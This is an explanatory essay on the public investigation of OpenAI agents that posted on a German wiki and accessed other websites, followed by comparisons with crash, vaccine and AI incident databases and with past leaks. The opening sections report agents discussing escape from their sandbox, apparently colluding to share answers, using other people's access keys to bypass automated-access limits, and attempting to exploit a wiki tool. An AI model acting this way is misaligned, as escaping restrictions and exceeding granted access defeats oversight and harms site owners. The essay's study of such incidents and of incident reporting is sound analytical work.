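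The Foundation wrote that volunteers are the first to encounter agents on its sites and clean up after them. Many of those volunteers are presumably not programmers. But the Foundation did not say that any of them had recognised these agents, and it stressed that the investigation was difficult and took a lot of effort. It also has security staff, unlike the owner of a school chemistry wiki.

Journalists contributed too. Reuters compared six sets of findings and arrived at a minimum that all the investigators it interviewed accepted. But nobody without technical training appears to have discovered a new site. That may be partly because few of them tried, since searching the web for an odd phrase from the German wiki takes no special skill. Working out whose agent wrote the phrase, or how to interpret 200,000 requests to a government database, is harder.

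### Mistakes in the retelling

Anyone can check a claim about the German wiki against the posts, or at least against the researchers' account. Several news reports contained errors. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described the exercise as probably a test of the agents' hacking abilities, but Von Arx's team had said it was a web look-up task. The Indian Express reported 1,800 posts, a tenth of the team's figure. A reader could correct both errors from the first page of collusion.wiki.

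Wikimedia's findings became more alarming as others repeated them. The Foundation wrote that agents' traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one of its data services in May. The Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Wikipedia’yı çökerten gizem çözüldü* (2026) reported that the agents had caused the outage, under a headline about Wikipedia itself crashing. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*, OpenAI had not verified that its agents contributed at all.

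The Wikimedia Foundation's own French version, *Des agents « voyous » d’OpenAI détectés dans des projets Wikimédia* (2026), translates "unsuccessful attempts" to exploit the note-taking tool as "tentatives réussies" (successful attempts). A later paragraph on the same page calls them unsuccessful, so a French reader could spot the mistake without knowing English.

Newsbeast's Greek headline, *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI χάκαραν 55 κυβερνητικές ιστοσελίδες*, described Asymmetric's list as 55 government websites hacked by OpenAI's agents. The list included private organisations, and Asymmetric did not claim that agents had hacked every site on it.

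The investigators also clarified and extended their own work. DeGraff had found that agents used other people's access keys to collect data from an FBI crime-statistics site. "The agents did not hack a private FBI database," the researchers explained in a statement quoted in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026). The site was meant to publish its data, and the agents had got around limits on automated access. Von Arx's team added ten sites to its report within a week. None of the groups appears to have retracted a main finding, but this is only mildly reassuring because so many of the smaller finds still lack independent confirmation.

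### What can go wrong when people publish traces?

Traces that agents leave can contain information about people. One of the access keys in the FBI case ended up in a public log at Vanderbilt University, where anyone could have copied it. An investigator who republished the log without removing the key would have made misuse more likely. Traces may also contain material from customers. The Indian Express mentions a case in which 53 images provided by users appeared on other sites.

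Reading the original German wiki compromises a visitor's privacy, because the site publicly records every visitor's internet address. Von Arx's team warns people about this and offers its own copy instead. The same records let the team see when OpenAI's employees had apparently visited. The addresses identify only the company, but the team still published evidence of what a fairly small group of people had read at work. The public interest seems strong enough to justify publishing this, since the visits helped to show whose agents they were and when the company knew.

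Removing names may not be enough to protect people. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) describes a model trained to recover a user's request from the list of sites an agent visited while searching the web for them. The model succeeded without seeing what the agent read or wrote there, and from several sessions it could also infer traits such as gender or political ideology. It remained effective when the researchers hid 40% of the record. The risk is smaller for the posts on the German wiki, because those agents were apparently doing OpenAI's exercises and not working for customers. It would be much greater if a company published the browsing records of agents that people use every day.

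Investigators can also blame the wrong company. In this case, they mostly searched for activity that resembled the posts on the German wiki, so they were likely to find more of OpenAI's agents and to miss other companies' agents that behaved differently. Now that the posts are public, anyone could copy their names and phrases to make unrelated activity look like OpenAI's. The caution that Cable's team showed over the Canadian requests will matter more as the clues become better known.

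### The records that outsiders still lacked

An opinion article in Diario Las Américas pointed out that the public knows only about the incidents that someone happened to find. It also gave two possible explanations for the wiki posts. The agents may have wanted to communicate and escape their restrictions, or training may simply have rewarded correct answers and so reinforced whatever habits produced them. The author thought the second more likely, but the posts don't show which is right, because agents would ask each other for answers in either case.

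Asymmetric wanted further records for the same reason. According to The Indian Express, it called in its report for investigators to analyse the models' transcripts and tool use, the targeted websites' internal logs, and records held by other services the agents had used. OpenAI controls the transcripts and tool-use records, but many different organisations hold the rest. Newsbeast reported that Majid warned the delay before OpenAI notified those affected could make a full investigation harder. Some of the services delete old records, so the evidence may be gone before anyone asks for it.

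Willison discussed an allegation, which OpenAI denies, that OpenAI's legal advisers had resisted efforts to widen an investigation. He could not see why the company would attempt a cover-up when the evidence was already on dozens of public websites. Yet the posts on DSE wiki had been public for more than three months before anyone outside OpenAI reported whose they were, and until then OpenAI could have kept the episode quiet without hiding any pages.

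According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI admitted to 80 or more losses of control, which gives some idea of how much outsiders had not seen. That figure counts incidents, while the outsiders mostly counted websites, so the share they missed can't be calculated from the two. OpenAI's own review was also unfinished in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was still working through petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of agent logs.

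## What happens when safety incident records are open to all?

AI developers keep most of their incident records private, so there is little evidence of how the public would use them. There is more from other fields where records are open. In the United States, anyone can download reports of crashes involving automated vehicles or of suspected vaccine side effects, and people have drawn both sound and badly mistaken conclusions from them. The AI Incident Database is also public and covers AI systems of all kinds, but it gets most of its information from the news.

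### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order, which it last amended in 2025. The order applies to 106 named companies and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving within the conditions it is designed for. A driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must stay alert. Companies must report a crash only if one of these systems was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

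NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current crash-reporting rules. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user" was hit. For automated driving systems, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, and many that only damaged property. But if another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and causes $500 of damage, the company usually doesn't have to report it.

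The five days start when the company hears of a crash, even if it has not confirmed the crash. NHTSA wants early warning of possible defects, and it rejected proposals for independent checks on the reports because they would cause delay. It investigates further when a report raises concerns.

Every month NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets that anyone can download. They list the company, the vehicle model, the month, the type of road and a short narrative of what happened. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies can ask the agency to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative.

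The narrative is the easiest field for laypeople to understand and often the most informative. Tesla had the narratives of its robotaxi crashes withheld until May 2026. In February, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* could report the number of crashes, the damage and two minor injuries, but little about the causes. When the narratives became public, they showed that humans had been driving remotely in at least two crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One operator had driven a car up a kerb and into a metal fence, and the other had hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 miles an hour.

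Someone who had blamed Tesla's software for all the crashes would have been wrong about those two. A statistician with the same redacted spreadsheet could not have corrected her, but anyone who had read a sentence or two of narrative could have. Tesla still withholds some explanations. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported that the company had redacted the reasons why two cars with driver assistance on were stationary in live traffic lanes when the crashes happened.

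### Why the firm with fewer crashes may be more dangerous

The published crash data do not include how many vehicles each company has on the road or how far they drive. Statisticians call either figure a denominator, because dividing the number of crashes by it gives a crash rate. The firms and figures in this example are invented.

| Invented example | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported | 40 | 5 |
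| Miles driven | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Crashes per million miles | 4 | 10 |
| Crashes the firm must report | Serious ones only | Nearly all |
| Serious crashes | 40 | 1 |
| Serious crashes per million miles | 4 | 2 |

If a newspaper ranked the firms by number of crashes, A would look eight times as dangerous as B. Dividing by miles driven reverses the order, because B crashes two and a half times as often per mile. But suppose A makes driver-assistance systems and has to report only serious crashes, while B runs robotaxis and has to report scraped bumpers too. If only one of B's five crashes was serious, B's rate of serious crashes per mile is half of A's.

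Even that conclusion is shaky, because it depends on a single crash. If B had had two more serious crashes, its rate would have been 6 per million miles and A would have looked safer again. With only five reported crashes in total, B's true rate for all reported crashes could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 23 per million miles. The firms may also drive in different places, and a million miles on an empty motorway are much easier than a million in central San Francisco.

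NHTSA's real data have these problems and others. A company whose cars automatically send crash data to headquarters may report more crashes than one that relies on owners' complaints, so better monitoring can make a company look worse. Several reports may describe the same crash. NHTSA provides an identification number to help readers spot these duplicates, but warns that the number is sometimes missing or wrong.

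Comparing crash totals between states can mislead readers. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports 1,352 automated vehicle crashes in California and 435 in Arizona. It presents the figures as a sign of where companies operate their vehicles, but a reader who saw only the totals might think California's roads were more dangerous.

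Some outlets try to calculate a rate. In February 2026, Gamereactor published an article headlined *Tesla's Robotaxi is currently four times more likely to crash*, which compared Tesla's cars with human drivers using an analysis by the website Electrek. Gamereactor did not explain how far the robotaxis had driven or which human crashes it was counting. The choice of human crashes matters because people who scrape a wall while parking often don't report it, whereas a robotaxi company has to. The comparison may be right, but readers can't judge it without those two details.

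NHTSA says it did not design the order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. In 2026 it declined to collect mileage because this would change the order's focus and add to companies' work. The omission does the agency little harm because it can ask for mileage during an investigation. The public, however, has only a list of crashes and must find the mileage elsewhere to calculate rates.

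### California's disengagement reports

California collected mileage, but people still misread its figures. Companies testing automated vehicles there had to report each year how far the vehicles had driven and how often they had **disengagements**. The state counted a disengagement when the automated mode was switched off because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. Dividing miles by disengagements gave a simple score, and a higher score seemed to mean a better car.

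Journalists used the reports to rank companies. Fortune (2017) ran the subheading "Waymo (Google) is leading", referring to total test miles, though it added that this was not the only measure. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Waymo had driven an average of 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019, compared with 12,221 for its rival Cruise. These figures look precise enough to put Waymo slightly ahead.

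But each company decided for itself whether safety had required the driver to take over. Critics said this let companies withhold information, according to VentureBeat. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* called disengagements a "messy statistic", because teams reported different things and some disengagements mattered much more than others. A cautious company that told its drivers to take over early could score worse than a reckless one.

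Some companies were missing from the comparison. The Robot Report noted that Tesla reported no testing in one year because its "Full Self-Driving" system legally counted as driver assistance. A reader who searched the reports for Tesla could have taken its absence to mean there was nothing to worry about.

The companies disliked the measure too. Waymo said that the measure did not "distinguish its performance from others", according to the law firm Fenwick. Crash records from the same state support Waymo's point. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, found that in one reporting year Cruise drove 131,676 miles, or 26% of the miles reported by all companies, but was involved in 21 of the 27 crashes. That is about 160 crashes per million miles, ten times the rate of the other companies combined. In two months of that year, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements. Cruise attributed its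 record partly to testing almost entirely in San Francisco, which may explain some of the gap.

In April 2026 California adopted rules that abolish disengagement reports. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must instead report every time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the software from driving reliably, even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened.

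The new California DMV rules also require companies to report each month on miles driven and on driverless vehicles that got stuck in traffic lanes. Companies must also report hard braking by test vehicles. For a system failure, the company must describe the cause in "plain language", with enough detail for "a non-technical person" to understand the circumstances. Companies must send crash reports to the department in full, and the department can ask for camera footage and sensor data from the 30 seconds before the crash.

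These changes should give officials much better evidence, but it is too early to say whether they will help the public. The rules for the new monthly reports do not themselves require the department to publish them. The new definition may also miss some incidents that the old one caught. If a car works as designed but misjudges a cyclist, and the driver takes over in time, the company might argue that there was no malfunction to report.

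### VAERS and suspected vaccine side effects

Two US agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration, run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which has collected reports since 1990. Anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination, without showing that the vaccine caused it. A doctor named James Laidler once reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. VAERS accepted the report, and staff removed it only after contacting him and getting his permission.

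VAERS is this open for much the same reason as NHTSA. Trials may be too small to reveal a very rare side effect, so the first evidence may be reports from a few doctors who each suspect a problem but can't prove it. VAERS would lose those reports if it required proof.

Specialists look for *signals*, patterns that justify further investigation. One method is to compare vaccines by the share of their reports that mention a particular problem. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports about a new vaccine mention seizures, compared with 50 of 10,000 reports about other vaccines. The shares are 3% and 0.5%, so seizures are six times as common in the new vaccine's reports. This comparison doesn't require knowing how many people were vaccinated, but it can mislead if publicity has prompted people to report seizures after one vaccine and not others. Investigators therefore go on to examine medical records and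 studies that compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

Many people have skipped those later steps. In May 2021 the television presenter Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after receiving covid vaccines in the United States. The number came from VAERS, and the deaths did come after vaccination. But health workers had to report any death following a covid vaccination, whatever the cause, and more than 100 million Americans had been vaccinated by then. Nearly 0.9% of Americans die in a normal year, so among 100 million people of average age, about 70,000 would die each month without any vaccine. A few thousand reports are therefore no evidence that the vaccines were killing people. They don't prove that the vaccines were safe either, because VAERS doesn't receive a report of every death.

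The share of cases reported to VAERS varies widely by type of problem. Rosenthal and Chen (1995), in *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events*, estimated that VAERS received reports of about 70% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, but under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. People are more likely to report a problem that is severe, unusual or already associated with a vaccine. Because of this **reporting bias**, nobody can correct the totals by multiplying them all by the same number.

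Lawsuits can distort the register as well. Goodman and Nordin (2006), in *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System Reporting Source*, searched VAERS reports for signs of litigation. They found that most reports mentioning thimerosal, a preservative that some people blamed for autism, were connected to lawsuits, as were many reports about autism. Anyone who counted these reports over time would have seen an apparent increase in harm that was partly due to litigation. Goodman and Nordin could detect this only because VAERS publishes the text of its reports as well as the totals.

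VAERS has also helped to detect real harm. In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, in vaccinated infants. Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The CDC calculated that after about 1.5 million doses, 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by chance alone.

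A layperson, or a hasty statistician, might have dismissed the reports based on those numbers. But VAERS had probably received only some of the cases, and the clustering soon after vaccination was suspicious. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine while it investigated.

Murphy and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine*, compared 429 infants with intussusception with 1,763 healthy infants of similar age, born at the same hospitals. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after the first dose. The researchers estimated that a national vaccination programme would cause one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer had already withdrawn the vaccine in October 1999.

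Readers could not have told from the total number of reports which vaccine posed a real danger. The covid vaccines drew an alarming number of reports, but these were weak evidence of harm. The reports about RotaShield were an early sign of a real danger, even though there were no more of them than would be expected by chance.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, which became public in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. McGregor (2021) explains in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Incidents by Cataloging Incidents* that the database follows the example of aviation, where investigators record accidents so that others can avoid repeating them. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it belongs to a new incident or one already listed. For example, the database treats the many articles about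 an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as reports of one incident.

A citizen can use the database without much training, because the articles are mostly in ordinary language. She can find out whether a type of harm has already happened, in what circumstances, and whether something similar has happened elsewhere. If a company says that nobody could have foreseen a failure, one earlier case may be enough to refute that claim.

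The database is a poor guide to how often such harm occurs. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents from it for 2024, a rise of 56.4% on the previous year. The rise may mean that AI became more dangerous, but people were also using AI more and journalists were writing about it more. The count also depends on how many articles volunteers submit and how quickly the editors process them.

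NHTSA's figures suggest how much the database misses. Companies reported 927 crashes involving automated vehicles in a recent twelve-month period, according to the California State Assembly. That is about four times the number of incidents the database recorded for all kinds of AI in 2024. The comparison is rough because many of the crashes were too minor to interest a newspaper, but a database built on news stories will miss them for the same reason.

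Ranking AI companies by their number of entries would be even less reliable than ranking carmakers by crashes. Journalists write more about famous companies, and nobody publishes a count of tasks comparable to miles driven. A company that keeps its failures secret will also rank better than one that reports them. The database could not have listed most of OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control before California's lawsuit revealed them.

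### Which repairs helped?

Warnings seem to have helped least. NHTSA's data page explains at length that the figures aren't adjusted for mileage and don't represent all crashes, and the CDC makes people accept a statement of VAERS's limitations before they search it. But people who hear a total on television don't see these warnings. The warnings may have limited the misuse, but they clearly did not prevent it.

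Comparing companies requires *denominators*, and mileage is easy to publish. NHTSA's objection that reporting it would burden companies is weak now that California requires companies testing there to report it monthly. But California's old reports show that a denominator is not enough when each company decides what to count. Better *definitions* fix part of that problem, but changing them makes trends harder to follow. NHTSA dropped some minor crashes from its reporting rules in 2025, so a fall in reports since then would not necessarily mean that the roads had become safer.

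The remedy with the best record is a permanent body that investigates the reports and publishes its analysis alongside them. The CDC recognised the RotaShield safety signal from 15 reports, and researchers could then measure the risk because they had access to hospital records that were not in VAERS. NHTSA says that reports about driver assistance have informed numerous investigations. The AI Incident Database has editors, but it can't investigate incidents in this way because it has no power to demand a company's records.

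Even with such a body, the public still needs access to the records. Journalists quickly found the crashes with remote drivers once the Tesla narratives were released, and outside researchers found the effect of lawsuits on VAERS. In both cases, the text of individual reports was more useful to outsiders than the totals. California plans to publish totals in an annual summary of AI incidents and withhold the individual reports, which is nearly the opposite of what worked for cars and vaccines.

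## Should leaked documents be published whole or through journalists?

Leaks sometimes reveal individual records that companies and governments keep private, and someone then has to decide how much to publish and what to remove. A publisher can put everything online and leave readers to interpret it, or journalists can read the documents and publish only their articles. Most big leaks have fallen between these two approaches, including the best-known ones from US diplomats, Facebook and a British climate research centre.

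| Release | Who selected | Who verified | Who redacted | Could readers check the originals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate emails, November 2009 | An unidentified hacker | Nobody beforehand | Apparently nobody | Yes, but only the emails the hacker chose |
| US cables, from November 2010 | Newspapers working with WikiLeaks | The newspapers | The newspapers and WikiLeaks | Yes, for the cables published |
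| The same cables, September 2011 | Nobody | Nobody at that stage | Nobody | Yes, all of them |
| Facebook documents, September 2021 | One newspaper | The newspaper | The newspaper | Not at first |
| Facebook documents, October 2021 | 17 news organisations | Each newsroom | The whistleblower's lawyers | Mostly not |
| Facebook documents, October 2023 | The whistleblower, by what she copied | A Harvard laboratory | The laboratory, after requests from the company | Yes, with a free account |

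### Assange's "scientific journalism"

WikiLeaks, which the Australian activist Julian Assange founded in 2006, publishes secret documents from anonymous sources. In a December 2010 newspaper article, Assange (2010) wrote that WikiLeaks had coined "scientific journalism", in which readers could click through from a news story to the document behind it and judge for themselves whether the story was true. Press Gazette's *Wikileaks founder Julian Assange* (2010) reports that he had earlier said facts should be verifiable "as far as possible", as in science.

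Scientific journalism requires publishers to release the documents a story relies on, but not everything they hold. People often confuse the two. Lemire (2010) thought that linking stories to their source documents was WikiLeaks' main legacy. He argued that OpenLeaks, a rival project that planned to leave publication to the media, missed the point because newspapers had always received leaks.

Assange also thought newspapers held too much back. In *Can WikiLeaks Save Journalism and Democracy?*, Rosner quotes him saying he started the site for journalists who had material they couldn't publish "for legal reasons or space reasons". In an interview excerpted in Rhizome's *Hans Ulrich Obrist In Conversation with Julian Assange*, he complained that The Guardian had pulled three stories from its website, and The Telegraph one, without telling readers that legal threats were the reason.

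In April 2010, WikiLeaks had already released a short edited version and a much longer version of a video of US helicopters killing two Reuters journalists and several other people in Iraq. A commenter in the forum thread *We never censor* (2010) quoted critics who called the short version misleading because it did not make clear that there were clashes nearby and that one of the men had a rocket-propelled grenade. Viewers would have found that complaint much harder to judge if WikiLeaks had published only the edited version.

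Assange wrote in his article that the cables showed Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war "was fixed to protect 'US interests'". In the cable, an American diplomat reports that a British defence official promised Britain had "put measures in place to protect your interests". The cable does not describe the measures or show whether they affected the inquiry's findings. Anyone who opened it could therefore see that "fixed" is Assange's interpretation. They could also see that the cable is one diplomat's account of what an official said, which could be wrong even though the cable is genuine.

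### The newspaper partners and the unredacted cables

In 2010, WikiLeaks released 76,000 US government documents from the war in Afghanistan, 392,000 from Iraq, and the first of about 250,000 US diplomatic cables, according to a profile of Assange hosted by Haverford College. It gave newspapers early access to all three sets.

The arrangement changed with each release. In July the newspapers removed informants' names from the Afghan documents they printed, but WikiLeaks left some names in its own, much larger release. WikiLeaks removed far more from the Iraq files. Newspapers including The Guardian, The New York Times, El País and Der Spiegel then chose which cables to report and removed names that might put someone in danger, and WikiLeaks published the same redacted versions.

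This was close to what Assange had promised, but it was slow. By August 2011 WikiLeaks had published fewer than a tenth of the cables. Readers could check what the newspapers had written, but they couldn't tell what the newspapers had left out.

The arrangement collapsed that summer. Two Guardian journalists had printed the password to an encrypted file containing all the cables in a book about WikiLeaks. They believed the password was out of date, but copies of the file were already circulating online, and people eventually realized that the password opened them. In September WikiLeaks published the whole collection with the names included. It blamed The Guardian and argued that the cables were already available to anyone who looked. The newspapers condemned the decision.

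A review in Open Letters Monthly's *Splendide Mendax* says that negligence by WikiLeaks' leaders put hundreds of informants' lives in danger. The Guardian deserves some of the blame, since the file was useless without the password. The danger was real. An Ethiopian journalist named in one cable fled his country after officials questioned him about it. There is much less evidence of deaths. In 2013 a US general who had led a review of the leaks testified that he knew of nobody killed because the Afghan documents named them.

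The names added very little for most readers. A citizen checking whether a newspaper has reported a cable fairly rarely needs to know which local shopkeeper spoke to the embassy. The main benefit of the 2011 release was access to the other 90% of the cables, which no editor had selected. John Goetz, a former Der Spiegel reporter who worked with Assange, told Harper's (2023) that the result was "an archive of American diplomacy for those years".

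WikiLeaks could in principle have removed the names before publishing that archive, but at five minutes per cable, redacting all 250,000 would have taken one editor about ten years of full-time work. Publishers of AI transcripts would face the same problem, because the full set from the Hugging Face incident would take decades just to read.

Another objection is political. Raffi Khatchadourian of The New Yorker argues, in Daily Maverick's summary, that WikiLeaks' near-immunity from lawsuits is useful where laws are unjust, but that democratic governments keep secrets largely with their citizens' consent. This argument is weaker for AI companies because, although legislators have agreed to protect trade secrets, voters never chose which test results a company should withhold.

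### One newspaper and Facebook's reply

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied hundreds of internal documents. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began a series of articles based on them. Its article on Instagram, which Facebook owns, drew on the company's research into teenagers' mental health. According to one slide, the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

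Facebook said the Journal had misrepresented the research. Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), wrote in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the slides were for people who already understood the research's limitations. The "one in three" figure referred only to girls who had said they already struggled with body image. PhoneArena's *Facebook fires back after statistics show Instagram is toxic to teens* reported that on the other 11 issues in the slide, such as loneliness and anxiety, girls with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

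At first the data was not public, and The Hans India's *Instagram Not Toxic for Teens* noted that this made it extremely difficult to evaluate either side's interpretation. Facebook then published two of the slide decks with its own annotations, but only after the Journal warned that it was about to publish them, according to Input's *Facebook publishes heavily annotated research on Instagram's toxicity*. The Journal released six decks.

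Readers could now see how little evidence supported the famous figure. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it came from 150 respondents, out of a few thousand, and that Facebook had not designed the research to be nationally representative. Thirty per cent of 150 is 45 girls. Even if the 150 had been a random sample of girls with body image problems, the true figure could plausibly have been between 23% and 38%.

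Facebook was right that the figure did not apply to all teenage girls, but the misleading wording was on its own slide. A newspaper that had printed only that slide would have repeated the mistake, even though the document was genuine. Readers also needed to know which girls had answered the question.

Facebook's own interpretation had a similar weakness. According to Axios' *Facebook contests coverage of Instagram teens research* (2021), Facebook claimed that the full picture showed a largely positive effect on teenagers. Yet in an annotation quoted by Gizmodo Australia, Facebook warned that the research did not evaluate causal claims about Instagram and well-being. By that reasoning, girls' opinions can't show whether Instagram helps or harms them.

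Publishing the decks did not end the disagreement. The children's advocacy group Fairplay summarised the six studies in its *Research on Instagram and teens* and concluded that there was "no misrepresentation". That conclusion is too generous to the phrase "30% of teen girls", but anyone can now check it against the slides.

### From a consortium to a searchable archive

In October 2021, a wider group of 17 US news organisations obtained the redacted versions of the documents that Haugen's lawyers had given to Congress, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. NBC San Diego reported that each organisation worked on its own stories, but all could attend briefings that explained the documents. Readers learned about many more subjects, including the attack on the US Capitol and hate speech outside the United States. Seventeen newsrooms were also less likely than one to overlook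 something important, but the public still saw mostly articles and excerpts.

The technology website Gizmodo set out to publish the documents themselves. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, explains that Gizmodo was working with outside experts in computer science, journalism and civil liberties. They removed personal details about junior employees and users, as well as Facebook's methods for fighting problems such as sex trafficking. The work was slow, and the entries in the page's changelog add up to about 180 documents between April 2022 and June 2023, roughly a seventh of the more than 1,300 in the collection.

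Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab received a copy of the material anonymously in November 2021. In October 2023, it gave the public access to FBarchive, a searchable collection of about 20,000 images from more than 800 documents. According to The Journalist's Resource, anyone with a free account can search for a phrase such as "human trafficking" and tag the results. The lab hid the names of people such as ordinary engineers but not those of executives and politicians.

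It also wrote a glossary, because the documents were full of Facebook's internal jargon. The "audience problem" was the company's term for a long decline in the number of posts. Without the glossary, a reader could easily have taken the phrase for a complaint about Facebook's users. A similar glossary would have helped readers of the messages between OpenAI's agents, whose private words confused even the experts.

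The archive let people study subjects that journalists had left out. New America's *Meta's Missteps* pointed out that many details of how Facebook handled hate speech and misinformation had gone unreported. Researchers at the Shorenstein Center, also at Harvard, used the archive to describe the findings and methods of 19 internal studies, which made it harder to cherry-pick a single study to support an argument. But readers had waited two years, and by then the congressional hearings and most of the news coverage were long past.

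An archive's owner can have interests too. Meta, formerly Facebook, asked for more than 800 redactions. Harvard says its team made about 160 of them, nearly all to protect the privacy of junior staff or outsiders, according to *Disinformation scholar accuses Harvard of muzzling her work related to Facebook* (Bajak, 2023). Joan Donovan, who had planned a more ambitious archive at Harvard, alleges that the university curbed her work to protect donors with ties to the company. In her disclosure, published by Whistleblower Aid (2023), she says Harvard ended her job early even though she had raised ample funds.

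A foundation run by Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife had given Harvard $500 million. Harvard denies that donors interfered. It says that none of the gift went to Donovan's school and that her project ended because it had no faculty member to lead it. Harvard's figures on redactions suggest that its lab did not simply do what Meta asked, but they don't settle Donovan's claim, which is mostly about research that never took place.

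### What did "hide the decline" mean?

The climate emails show what can go wrong when readers get the originals first. In November 2009, shortly before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone hacked into a server at the University of East Anglia and posted more than 1,000 emails from its Climatic Research Unit. Schneier's *WikiLeaks* mentions that WikiLeaks hosted a copy.

The most notorious email dates from 1999, when Phil Jones, who later became the unit's director, was preparing a graph of temperatures over the past thousand years for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Thermometer records don't go back that far, so scientists estimate earlier temperatures from evidence such as tree rings. In parts of the far north, tree rings match thermometer readings well until about 1960. After that, the rings suggest temperatures fell, while thermometers show they rose.

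Jones told colleagues that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". Mike was the climate scientist Michael Mann, and the "trick" was a technique from a paper in the journal Nature. Jones had cut off one set of tree-ring temperature estimates at about 1960 and continued the line with measured temperatures. The decline he hid was in the tree-ring estimates, and his colleague Keith Briffa had discussed their mismatch with measured temperatures in a scientific paper the year before.

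Many readers thought Jones was hiding a fall in the Earth's temperature. Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, made that claim in The Washington Post. A careful citizen could have worked out from the email's date that there was no recent cooling to hide, because 1998 had been the warmest year on record. But to learn what had really declined, the citizen needed Briffa's research or someone who knew it.

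A House of Commons committee investigated and found that the phrase was not evidence of a plot to mislead. A panel led by Lord Oxburgh, a geologist, read eleven of the unit's papers and found no deliberate malpractice, though it was surprised that the scientists had not worked more closely with statisticians. A longer review led by Muir Russell, a former civil servant, concluded that the scientists' honesty and rigour were not in doubt.

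But the Russell review also found that the WMO graph was misleading. It said that scientists may have good reasons to cut off a series or join it to another, but should explain that they have done so. The mismatch matters to readers because if tree rings missed the recent warming, they may have missed warm periods in earlier centuries too. So Palin was wrong about what Jones had hidden, but Jones had still left out something readers of the graph would have wanted to know.

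The scientists' lack of openness drew stronger criticism. The Russell review found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" by the unit and the university. Jones had asked a colleague to delete emails about an international climate report. The office that enforces Britain's freedom of information law said the university had not handled requests properly, but the time limit for prosecution had passed. The public might never have learned this without the leak.

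To check whether the planet was warming, Russell's team downloaded temperature data from public sources and wrote its own program to analyse them. This took less than two days, and the results were similar to the unit's. Reading more emails would not have answered the question. Similarly, leaked messages between an AI company's employees might show that they were worried about a model or careless with it, but outsiders would need test data or access to the model to learn what it can do.

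The emails released in 2009 were also only a selection. In 2011 someone released about 5,000 more from the same theft. Readers in 2009 had original emails but didn't know how the hacker had chosen them, so they were less able to judge the evidence than it might seem.

### Sixteen anonymous disclosures about AI

Insiders at AI companies usually speak to journalists instead of releasing files themselves. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people with concerns about AI companies, tracked 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026. Its *Anonymous Sources* describes 16 that AIWI says related to AI safety. Most of these reached the public mainly through the press, and the number of insiders per case ranged from one to more than 30.

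"AI safety" is a loose label for these cases, which include delays to OpenAI's data centres as well as requests to xAI's chatbot for child abuse material. AIWI also credits the disclosures with consequences that may have had other causes. It notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after a Washington Post story about the company, but the police had probably begun preparing the raid before the story ran.

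AIWI's summaries mention internal documents or messages in only about a third of the sixteen cases. In the rest, readers apparently had to rely on what unnamed people had told a reporter. In April 2025, for example, the Financial Times cited eight people who knew about OpenAI's safety testing when it reported that the company had cut testing of its most important models from months to days. Readers couldn't question those people, but AIWI says METR, which had tested OpenAI's models, corroborated the story. Corroboration from a source who speaks openly, as METR did, can partly make up for the lack of a document.

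Reuters had stronger evidence when it revealed a 200-page Meta policy that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it. Documents like this are unusually easy for the public to understand because the text is most of the evidence. In this case, the scandal was that people had written and approved the rule.

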